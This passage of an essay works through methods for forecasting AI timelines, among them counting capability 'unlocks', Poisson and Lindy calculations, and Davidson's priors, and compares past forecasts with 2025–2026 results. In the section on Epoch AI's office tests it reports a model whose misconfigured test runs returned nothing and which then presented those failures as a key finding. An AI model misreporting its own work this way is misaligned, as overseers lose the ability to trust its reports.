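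METR's November update tested some work that is harder to check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that a gap remains, but telling whether it is closing would require results from several generations of models on the same tasks.

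## Can a rate of unlocks support a forecast?

Besiroglu put the rate of past unlocks at one every three years and named three capabilities that were still missing. At that rate, three more unlocks would take nine years on average. Counting from April 2025, when he spoke to Patel, the last would arrive on average in spring 2034, about six years before Besiroglu's own date for full automation of remote work and eleven years before Erdil's.

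Their dates were later partly because they expected compute to run short. The argument therefore leads to very different answers depending on whether one counts years or orders of magnitude of compute.

### Three more unlocks by the calendar

The simplest way to allow for luck is a Poisson process, in which an unlock is equally likely to arrive at any moment, whatever has happened before. If unlocks arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the chance that at least three arrive within *t* years is:

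1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> × (1 + λ*t* + (λ*t*)<sup>2</sup>/2)

With λ at one third, this chance reaches 10% after 3.3 years, 50% after 8 years and 90% after 16. The 80% range therefore runs from the summer of 2028 to the spring of 2041. The same calculation for other numbers of missing unlocks gives these waits in years:

| Unlocks still missing | Average | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.3 to 6.9 |
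| 2 | 6 | 5.0 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.0 | 3.3 to 16.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 14.0 | 7.3 to 24.0 |
| 7 | 21 | 20.0 | 11.7 to 31.6 |

A forecaster who uses only the calendar rate has to assume that seven unlocks are missing to arrive at Erdil's date of 2045. If only three are missing, the chance that all arrive within ten years is 65%, about twice the chance Erdil gave that month for full automation in the same period. So the calendar rate alone supports shorter timelines than either guest held.

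### Three more unlocks by compute

At one unlock per three orders of magnitude of compute growth, three more unlocks would require nine orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thought the economy could supply three or four, enough for an expected 1 to 1.3 unlocks. If unlocks arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of getting all three before compute stops growing is between 8% and 15%.

Counting unlocks per three years gives the same rate as counting them per three orders of magnitude of compute only if compute grows tenfold a year. Measured growth is four- to fivefold a year.

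| Yearly growth in training compute | Orders of magnitude in three years | Years for three orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Fivefold | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Tenfold | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At the measured rates, compute would grow by three or four orders of magnitude in four to seven years. If cheaper chips and ordinary economic growth then added one order of magnitude a decade, the other five or six orders would take 50 to 60 years. The third unlock would come after 2080, whereas a forecast based on calendar time puts it in 2034.

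Better methods can narrow this gap. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, which is worth 0.78 orders of magnitude of effective compute. From AlexNet to Grok 3, actual compute grew by nine orders of magnitude in 12.4 years. If methods improved at the sixfold rate throughout, they added another 9.6. Three unlocks therefore took 18.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and three more would take the same again. If actual compute supplies only 3.5 of these, methods have to supply the other 15.1:

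15.1 / 0.78 ≈ 19 years

That gives 2044, close to Erdil's date, although he extrapolated revenue. The date is fairly stable, since a threefold yearly gain from methods gives 2049 and a ninefold gain gives 2043. A faster gain shortens the wait, but it also implies that each past unlock took more effective compute.

This is probably the most coherent version of Besiroglu's argument, but it assumes that methods will keep improving at the same pace after compute stops growing. Erdil doubts this, because finding and using better methods takes compute. The wait is longer than 19 years if he is right, but it could be much shorter if AI systems speed up the research.

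Compute is also becoming a poor measure to count unlocks against, because some of the record-setting Claude models of 2026 took less compute to train than Grok 3. Pre-training loss has the advantage of reflecting better methods as well as more compute. But as Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who watched only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

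### What three events can establish

Even on a generous reading, the rate is based on three events in about twelve years. The 95% interval for the rate runs from one unlock every 19 years to one every 1.4 years. At the slowest rate, 0.62 events are expected in twelve years, and the chance of three or more is 2.5%. At the fastest, 8.8 are expected, and the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%. Three missing unlocks would take 58 years on average at the slowest rate and four at the fastest.

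A forecast has to combine this uncertainty with the luck of future arrivals. If the last three unlocks took twelve years and the next three arrive at the same unknown rate, the ratio of the two waits follows a standard distribution (an F distribution with 6 and 6 degrees of freedom). Its median is 1 and its 90th percentile is 3.05. The next three unlocks are then as likely to take more than twelve years as less, and the 80% range is:

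12 / 3.05 ≈ 4 years to 12 × 3.05 ≈ 37 years

Counted from April 2025, that range is 2029 to 2062. A forecaster who knew that the true rate was one unlock every four years would have a range of 4 to 21 years, so not knowing the rate adds 16 years to the upper end.

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman counted one major breakthrough in the roughly two years from GPT-4 to o3, thought that AGI would need several more, and concluded that it should take at least twice that long. But a single event in two years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one every four months to one every 79 years.

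Newman also thought that AGI within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough a year as large as reasoning models. This is more likely than his rate might suggest. If breakthroughs arrive at random once every two years on average, there is a 19% chance of three or more in the next three years.

A longer list narrows the interval but doesn't settle which abilities belong on it. Adding the six abilities that Besiroglu left out, such as translation and protein structure, gives nine unlocks in twelve years and a 95% interval of one every 0.7 to 2.9 years. That excludes Besiroglu's own figure of one every three years. These intervals account only for chance in when unlocks arrive, so disagreement between lists adds further uncertainty.

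### How many are missing, and how they arrive

The number of missing unlocks matters even more than the rate. At a rate of one unlock every three years, the chance that AI gains all the missing ones within ten years is 96% if one is missing, 65% if three are and 5% if seven are. Besiroglu offered his three only as examples of what might be needed. The number could easily be higher, or it could be lower if two of them are the same problem.

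The nine-year average also assumes that unlocks arrive one at a time. Besiroglu's rate describes how often some new capability arrives, not how long a particular one takes. Researchers work on agency, long tasks and multimodal understanding at the same time, so the time until all three arrive depends on how those efforts are related.

| How the missing three arrive | Average wait for the last |
|---|---|
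| Together, from one method that takes three years on average | 3 years |
| In parallel, each taking three years on average | 5.5 years |
| One after another, three years apart on average | 9 years |
| In parallel, each taking nine years on average | 16.5 years |

The last row is a fair comparison because it starts at the same rate as Besiroglu's. If three open problems each take nine years on average, researchers solve the first after an average of three years. With two left, the next takes another four and a half years, and the last takes nine more. Anyone who forecasts with a steady rate of unlocks therefore assumes that researchers never start to run out of missing capabilities, which is odd when the purpose of the forecast is to estimate when they will run out.

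A Poisson process also treats unlocks as independent, so progress on one has no effect on the wait for the next. But developers made reasoning models by training language models further, so those two unlocks were clearly related. If each unlock makes the next one easier, the remaining ones should come sooner than the average rate suggests. Unlocks can also share a bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or of training data for long tasks. That would delay all of them at once, making very long waits more likely than the calculation implies.

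### How counting can hide a slowdown

*Question 5*, an essay about what it calls the "timeline hyperparameter", drops the assumption of a constant rate. It asks how many major breakthroughs remain before AGI, how long the next one will take, and whether each one speeds up the next, delays it or does neither. Problems of all three kinds exist. For example, a sudoku gets easier as the grid fills up, while a chess player often has to think harder after the opening.

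The essay's example is a forecaster called Bob, who thinks that two breakthroughs remain before AGI and that the first is less than three years away. AGI itself is a third step, so if each wait is shorter than the one before, the total is under nine years. Whether the waits get shorter or longer makes a large difference. If the first wait is exactly three years, the total is 7.3 years if each wait is 20% shorter than the last and 11.4 years if each is 25% longer.

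A reader pointed out in the comments that breakthroughs can arrive faster and faster while progress slows. In the reader's example, "Zeno's breakthrough", the waits between discoveries in a field shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on (the harmonic series), but each discovery adds half as much knowledge as the one before.

| Discovery | Time of arrival | Knowledge added | Knowledge per unit of time since the last |
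|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 1/16 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 1/32 | 0.19 |

The harmonic series grows without limit, but so slowly that the number of discoveries rises roughly exponentially with time. Total knowledge never reaches 2. Someone who counts every discovery of at least 1/16 as a breakthrough sees five at shrinking intervals, and then no more. They can extend the trend by one more breakthrough if they lower the threshold to 1/32.

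The essay's author replied that an eighth or a sixteenth of a unit hardly deserves to be called a breakthrough. The reader answered that the same problem would arise, less obviously, if each discovery were 99% as large as the last. Knowledge would then arrive faster and faster until about the hundredth discovery and slow down after that, because until then the waits between discoveries would shrink by more than the discoveries did. A count of discoveries would therefore be a reasonable guide for a long time before it became misleading.

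Besiroglu's list may contain the opposite error. Its first entry, game play, is the narrowest, while language and reasoning each cover many tasks. If unlocks are getting larger, progress is accelerating even when the gaps between them stay equal. Epoch AI's capability index is some evidence of this, having risen 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, although it relies heavily on mathematics and programming. If unlocks sped up in the same proportion, three more would take just under four years.

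### The time since the last breakthrough

Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again, so it needs no average rate. When he wrote, nine years had passed since the transformer, so he put the median wait for an equally important advance at nine years and the chance of one within three years at 25%.

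These figures follow from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between the two advances. Let *a* be the years since the last advance and *r* a possible number of years until the next. The next advance comes within *r* years if the share of the interval that has already passed is at least *a*/(*a* + *r*). Every share is equally likely, so:

chance within *r* years = 1 − *a*/(*a* + *r*) = *r*/(*a* + *r*)

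This equals one half when *r* = *a*, and one quarter when *r* = *a*/3. For comparison, the last column below gives the waits under a constant rate with the same median as the transformer forecast.

| Chance that it has arrived | As important as the transformer | As important as deep learning | Constant rate, median of nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years | 9 years |
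| 75% | 27 years | 48 years | 18 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years | 30 years |

Lindy's law gives more weight to both very short and very long waits. Alexander stressed the short ones. By this calculation, an advance as large as the transformer or deep learning has a one-in-four chance of arriving within three to five years, although people who think AGI needs a new paradigm often conclude that it must be far away.

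The law has another version with different numbers. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long detectable signs of alien technology might last, assumes that the average remaining lifetime is proportional to age. If the constant of proportionality is *c*, the chance of lasting beyond age *L* is proportional to:

*L*<sup>−(1 + 1/*c*)</sup>

"Nine more years" means something different depending on whether it is a median or an average. If the average remaining wait equals the nine years already passed, so that *c* is 1, the median is only 3.7 years, and there is a 25% chance that the wait ends within 1.4 years. Alexander's version has no finite average, because very long waits are too likely.

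Alexander argued that even if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, the time between advances stays roughly constant because fields tend to attract more people as they age. He added that AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate. He also expected a new paradigm to become useful quickly, because developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the large clusters now exist. This argument is weaker if the new paradigm needs a different kind of hardware or data.

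The calculation still depends on a list, but only on its latest entry. Alexander's list dates reasoning models to 2024. If they were as important as the transformer, the median wait falls to two years, with a 25% chance of an advance within eight months. He also forecasts only one advance, but Besiroglu's argument requires several.

### Counting insights instead of capabilities

The Median Group built an AI timelines model that counts insights. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes a passage that defines an insight as an advance in understanding that raises ability without using more resources. This definition is meant to separate progress in understanding from growth in computing power, which Besiroglu's rate combines.

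According to a review of timeline models by Epoch AI, the model has two main inputs. One is a list of discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a design for networks that process sequences, with a straight line fitted to the dates since 1945. The other is a guess at what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. If they found a share *f* in *T* years and continue at the same pace, then:

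years remaining = *T* × (1 − *f*)/*f*

If researchers gained 90% of the insights they need in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, the rest would take nine more years at the same average rate. If they have half, the rest would take 81 years, and if they have a tenth, 729 years. The forecast depends far more on this guess about the fraction than on the historical list.

Users can enter their own estimate of the share or use a Pareto distribution, which gives substantial weight to very large totals. Epoch AI's summary of the results gives a 4% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000. A Pareto exponent of about 0.25 roughly reproduces these figures. At that exponent, the median number of insights needed is 16 times the number already found, which is why the median date is so remote.

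When Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five quantitative models, they gave this one 3%. According to the review, assuming a steady pace could be too optimistic if the easy insights came first, or too pessimistic if more research effort speeds up discovery.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to forecast AGI without listing the steps toward it. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody had yet built AGI.

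He began with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of an event that has not yet happened. After *n* failed attempts, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If each year counts as an attempt, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, and the chance of success in the next 16 years is 20%. But the rule's starting probability is too high. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that researchers using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years.

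Davidson therefore made the starting chance an input, which he called the first-trial probability. The other inputs are the date when serious work began, the definition of an attempt, and a number of "virtual successes" that controls how fast repeated failure lowers the estimate. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*X*, the chance in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure for the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 gives a simple result:

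chance of AGI by 2036 = 16/(*X* + 79)

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |

Davidson preferred 1/300, after looking at how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures had taken. An attempt can also be defined as a 1% increase in total research effort or in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system. His central estimate rises to 8% with the research definition and 15% with the compute definition, because both quantities were growing fast and the coming years would contain many more attempts. If compute grows fivefold a year, it passes about 160 of these 1% steps each year. He gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30%, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failures up to 2020. This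 gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

Davidson also tested what happens if AGI requires several separate achievements. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held fixed, his estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The number of requirements has little effect because his model assumes only that at least one is still unmet. He avoided saying how many remained because that would have required the judgements about the state of AI that he was trying to leave out. Besiroglu's argument is largely a judgement about the state of AI.

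Because the formula leaves out that evidence, its estimate fell while AI systems learned to write working software and began to solve research problems in mathematics. By the end of 2026, six more years had passed without AGI, and the formula with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives only a 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036. Epoch AI's 2022 summary listed the omission as a reason to think the near-term figures were too high, because the AI systems of the time were far from AGI. The omission is now more likely to make the figures too low.

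The methods give very different chances for the period to the end of 2036, partly because they forecast different events:

| Method | Event | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar rate, known exactly | Three more unlocks after April 2025 | 75% |
| Three unlocks in twelve years, rate uncertain | Three more unlocks after April 2025 | 49% |
| Alexander's Lindy calculation | One advance as important as the transformer | 53% |
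| Davidson's priors | AGI | 8% |
| Median Group's model | AGI or transformative AI | About 5%, by interpolation |

Three unlocks amount to full automation of remote work only if the list of missing capabilities is complete.

### The best case for counting

The main argument for counting is that no trend line measures full automation directly, so a forecaster who extends one has to make a judgement somewhere. This is true even of Erdil's preferred series, Nvidia's revenue. It had grown exponentially over the longer period, and extending that growth gave his figure of seven to eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown almost linearly, adding about $20 billion to the annual rate each quarter. At that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach his threshold of $20 trillion.

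Erdil chose a middle path, partly because fast growth can end abruptly. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom. Unlike extrapolating revenue, listing missing capabilities at least requires a forecaster to name what AI still can't do.

One reply is that capability trends are far better measured than the rate of unlocks. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on dozens of benchmarks and well over a hundred models, while the unlock rate is based on three data points. A trend can also reflect the effects of new methods without anyone listing them. Alexander argues that developers will look for a new paradigm when the current one stops improving, and that progress will continue from there, so extending the current trend may work even if language models can't reach AGI by themselves.

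The history of the index only partly supports this. Progress continued when reasoning models arrived, but at more than twice the old rate, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted too little progress. Trends also become harder to measure as models improve. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, METR's older set of tasks had become mostly too easy to measure the time horizons of the best models.

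Nobody knows what score on the index, or what time horizon, corresponds to automating all remote work. This is a serious problem for any forecast from trends, but forecasts from counting unlocks have a similar problem, because nobody knows how many more are needed.

A third approach tries to estimate the threshold itself. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a series of forecasts based on how much compute it would take to train a system like the human brain. Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020 estimated this and allowed for better algorithms. Later models by Davidson and Epoch AI added the effect of AI on research by dividing research into tasks and forecasting when AI would automate them. None of these forecasts requires a count of breakthroughs, but their thresholds are very uncertain too. Cotra's estimates of the compute required ran from about 10<sup>24</sup>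 FLOP, based on one human lifetime, to about 10<sup>52</sup>, based on the whole of evolution. At Besiroglu's rate of one unlock per three orders of magnitude, that range would span about nine unlocks.

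## How have forecasts of missing capabilities turned out?

In April 2025, Besiroglu and Erdil named to Patel three abilities that AI still lacked and several events that would change their minds. Less than two years later, it is too early to test a forecast for 2045, but not too early to check on those abilities and events.

### Coherence over long tasks

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the models of March 2025 could not reliably do even low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days.

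OpenAI's agents still often fail at much shorter tasks, according to the company's figures from November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

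*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. Converting the same models' capability scores into METR's units gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

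The 12-minute figure is compatible with 46% success at two to four hours if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. From 12 minutes to three hours, task length doubles almost four times, and the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 (80%) to just below even. Each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. Such an agent can finish some very long tasks and still be too unreliable to do short ones unsupervised.

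Part of Naam's gap probably comes from comparing different kinds of work. A company's own tasks include vague requests and perhaps some that nobody could complete. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, is far ahead of the other two.

According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues found in METR's November 2026 update that time horizons kept growing exponentially on some kinds of work, but that the models were weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

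Coherence may also be less of a separate ability than Besiroglu assumed. Cotra points out that a team can nearly always divide a year-long software project into smaller pieces, although several people can rarely share an hour of debugging. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the others, and together they might make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

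### Agency in office work

Epoch AI tested models' agency by giving them its employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task.

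Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. This doesn't mean they automated 65% of the work, because a supervisor would have sent back every task, and the criteria they met may have been the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of its test runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

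A second round followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to keep their first attempt and prefer their own output to better work by people.

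If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in a month. The test may understate progress, because Epoch AI removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps a test useful, but the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready, and a list of missing capabilities has the same bias.

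### Seeing as well as reading

Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of simple skills, from 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question.

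A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get five in a row right about 86% of the time. A small error rate can therefore become a serious problem in office work, where a task may require reading a screen correctly hundreds of times.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The method behind the last unlock on Besiroglu's list therefore seems to help little with the vision part of "full multimodal understanding". That phrase also covers combining images, sound and text during a long task, which separate questions can't test.

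### The markers that the speakers chose

| Marker | Who named it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can book a flight by the end of 2025 | Erdil | Met, with a person supervising |
| AI finishes any unfamiliar new game from Steam | Besiroglu | Partly met, for one game |
| OpenAI has revenue of $100 billion | Besiroglu, about 40% likely | Open, since he gave no deadline |
| OpenAI has revenue of $500 billion | Besiroglu | Not met |

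In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and make bookings with the user's approval. Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, rose that year. OpenAI's first computer-use agent scored 38% in January, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66% in November on a revised version of the tasks, compared with about 72% for people. Fortune reports that by December 2026 OpenAI was selling agents that send email and make purchases through a user's accounts for $20 a month.

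Patel gave more weight than Erdil to whether a model could book a flight, because other computer work consists of similar steps. Erdil replied that everything people do in the world consists of moving parts of their bodies, and that the difficulty lies in combining the movements. Epoch AI's office tests support Erdil's view, since models that can do most of the steps still deliver work that a person has to fix.

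The best evidence on games comes from Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards. A model has to click on the right things and plan over a long run without help. Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen found for Epoch AI that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98% (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

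The original game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data included a great deal about it. Epoch AI therefore also tested the models on the sequel, which came out in 2026.

| Hardest difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | 17% | 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2 | 35% | 95% |

The sequel's hardest setting is easier for people too, so the raw scores don't show how the model compares with them. The top players' odds of winning are about 28 times the model's in the original and 35 times in the sequel. The model knows less about the sequel but is only slightly further behind in it, which suggests that it relies on more than remembered advice.

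This result falls short of Besiroglu's test. He wanted an arbitrary game, without tutorials or earlier versions in the training data, but Epoch AI chose one game, the sequel to a famous one. Card games also give a player unlimited time to think, while many games on Steam require fast movement through a three-dimensional world. Still, the result is a large improvement since April 2025, when Patel's guests were discussing a Claude model stuck in a cave in Pokémon.

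Besiroglu said that $100 billion in revenue would not change his views much, but that $500 billion would. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of $68 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue had grown 47% from the previous quarter. At that pace, Anthropic would reach a yearly rate of $500 billion in a little over five quarters, but growth was clearly slowing, down from 144% the quarter before.

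### Erdil's errors on mathematics and revenue

Erdil had begun to correct his forecasts before he spoke to Patel. In early 2025, he and Barnett reviewed his predictions from November 2023. Erdil said he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and had expected models to take perhaps twice as long to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had also expected the leading AI companies to have annual revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion in ten years, but by early 2025 that level looked likely in 2028 or 2029.

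Even the corrected revenue forecast was too slow at the lower end. Anthropic's quarterly growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic alone passed $30 billion about seven years before Erdil's original date.

Models have also done more in mathematics than both guests described to Patel. Besiroglu said that models solved neatly separated problems well but were poor at finding new conceptual schemes. Erdil asked whether a reasoning model had ever produced a mathematical concept even slightly interesting to a mathematician, and Patel objected that such models had existed for only six months. About a year later, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and in November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, which volunteers then verified in Lean. Erdil's question, read strictly, is still open,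 because resolving a known conjecture is different from inventing a concept. But Erdil also said that models showed no interesting recombination of ideas, and it is hard to see how they could have solved these problems without any.

Erdil treated revenue as the more important error. He explained in a forum comment that his expectations for mathematics and revenue had been too slow by a factor of two or three, but that agency and coherence over long contexts had improved roughly "on trend". Erdil therefore shortened his estimate for automating all remote work from 40 years to 30 instead of halving it. Later estimates came down further:

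| When Erdil gave the estimate | Median wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 40 years | 2063 |
| Early 2025 | 30 years | 2055 |
| April 2025 | 20 years | 2045 |
| November 2026 | About 13 years | 2040 |

The exact question varied, which may partly explain the ten-year difference between forecasts made a few months apart in 2025. Still, the forecast date moved 23 years closer in three years. By November 2026 Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, although according to the summary of the 2025 podcast, both guests had found an intelligence explosion implausible.

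Barnett had already objected that if every revision shortens a forecast, the forecaster can predict the direction of the next revision and should make the change now. Erdil answered that he had not revised his views often enough to suspect a bias. Two more revisions in the same direction strengthen Barnett's objection, but all three could easily have gone the same way by chance.

### Forecasters who expected faster progress

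Cotra, whose timelines were much shorter than Erdil's in 2023, also underestimated progress on software. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already about 12 hours. The model at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. By March Cotra expected the longest time horizon to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

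Cotra's January forecast for a broader event has held up better. She gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and development by the end of 2026. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Ryan Greenblatt made the opposite error a year earlier. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalls thinking it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would bring models to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours by METR's original estimate. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but without the big jump he had considered possible. Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours six months after GPT-5's release.

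Forecasts in hours are also difficult to score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For Cotra's median of 24 hours, that gives a range of 10 to 55 hours, wider than her own uncertainty range.

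### What AI researchers predicted in 2016

The longest record of such forecasts comes from surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 352 of them in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asking when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Seven of these show how varied the errors were:

| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
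| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot did so by then |
| Beat the best StarCraft players from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar reached professional level in 2019 but did not overtake the best |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Codex, 2021 |
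| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 |
| Choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Proofs in 2026, though people still choose many of the problems |

If a forecast gives an event a 50% chance of happening by a certain date, the event should happen before then about half the time, so a single early arrival doesn't make the forecast a mistake. But the two mathematics forecasts were wrong by 25 years or more. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, compared with 90 for the best student.

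The researchers put the five milestones other than laundry and StarCraft in the right order, but they were much worse at predicting the time between them. They spread the five over 39 years, from 2020 to 2059, and AI reached them all within a span of about seven years, if the 2026 proofs count as the last one. Researchers who can tell which of two abilities is harder may still have little idea how much longer the harder one will take, and forecasting from missing capabilities requires knowing both.

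Laundry fits Moravec's paradox, since most people find it easy. The StarCraft milestone, by contrast, may have remained unmet for lack of effort, because few researchers were still trying to beat the best players after 2019.

Forecasts were less stable for broader questions. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their 2022 survey. When researchers were asked instead about automating every occupation, the median date was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same technical achievement, so the 69-year gap shows how strongly the wording affected the answers.

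Specialists still disagree widely about the next few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had more than a hundred expert contributors, says progress could plausibly slow, continue steadily or accelerate sharply before 2030.

### How much the record says about the method

Events since April 2025 can show that a particular expectation was wrong, such as Erdil's for revenue, but they are much weaker evidence of whether counting unlocks is a good method. If unlocks arrive once every three years on average, there is a 57% chance of none in the twenty months after the podcast. If they arrive twice as often, the chance is still 33%. Seeing none would therefore favour the slower rate by less than two to one, and seeing exactly one would favour the faster rate by even less.

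Someone would also have to decide whether an unlock had occurred, and neither Besiroglu nor Erdil set a threshold beforehand for any of the three missing capabilities. A generous judge could count agency in software or research mathematics as an unlock, while a strict one could wait for an agent that meets Epoch AI's standard for employees.

The speakers' markers have a similar limit. AI passed the one that Erdil had called unimportant, while the two that would have changed Besiroglu's mind remain unmet or partly met. The speakers would have expected the evidence so far if full automation were decades away, but people with much shorter timelines would also expect it a few years before full automation.

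Erdil's successes and failures are not all evidence about the same claim. His view that mathematics would advance faster than agency has held up well, and Epoch AI likewise finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics. But he based that view on an argument about evolution, and he based his date partly on extrapolating revenue. To test counting fairly, several people could list the capabilities missing at fixed dates, such as 2012, 2016 and 2020, using only what researchers knew at the time, and then compare the resulting forecasts with what happened.

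### Predicting an ability from smaller models

Predictions based on model size can be tested much sooner than forecasts that look decades ahead. A developer trains small models, uses them to predict a larger model's score, and checks the prediction when the larger model is ready.

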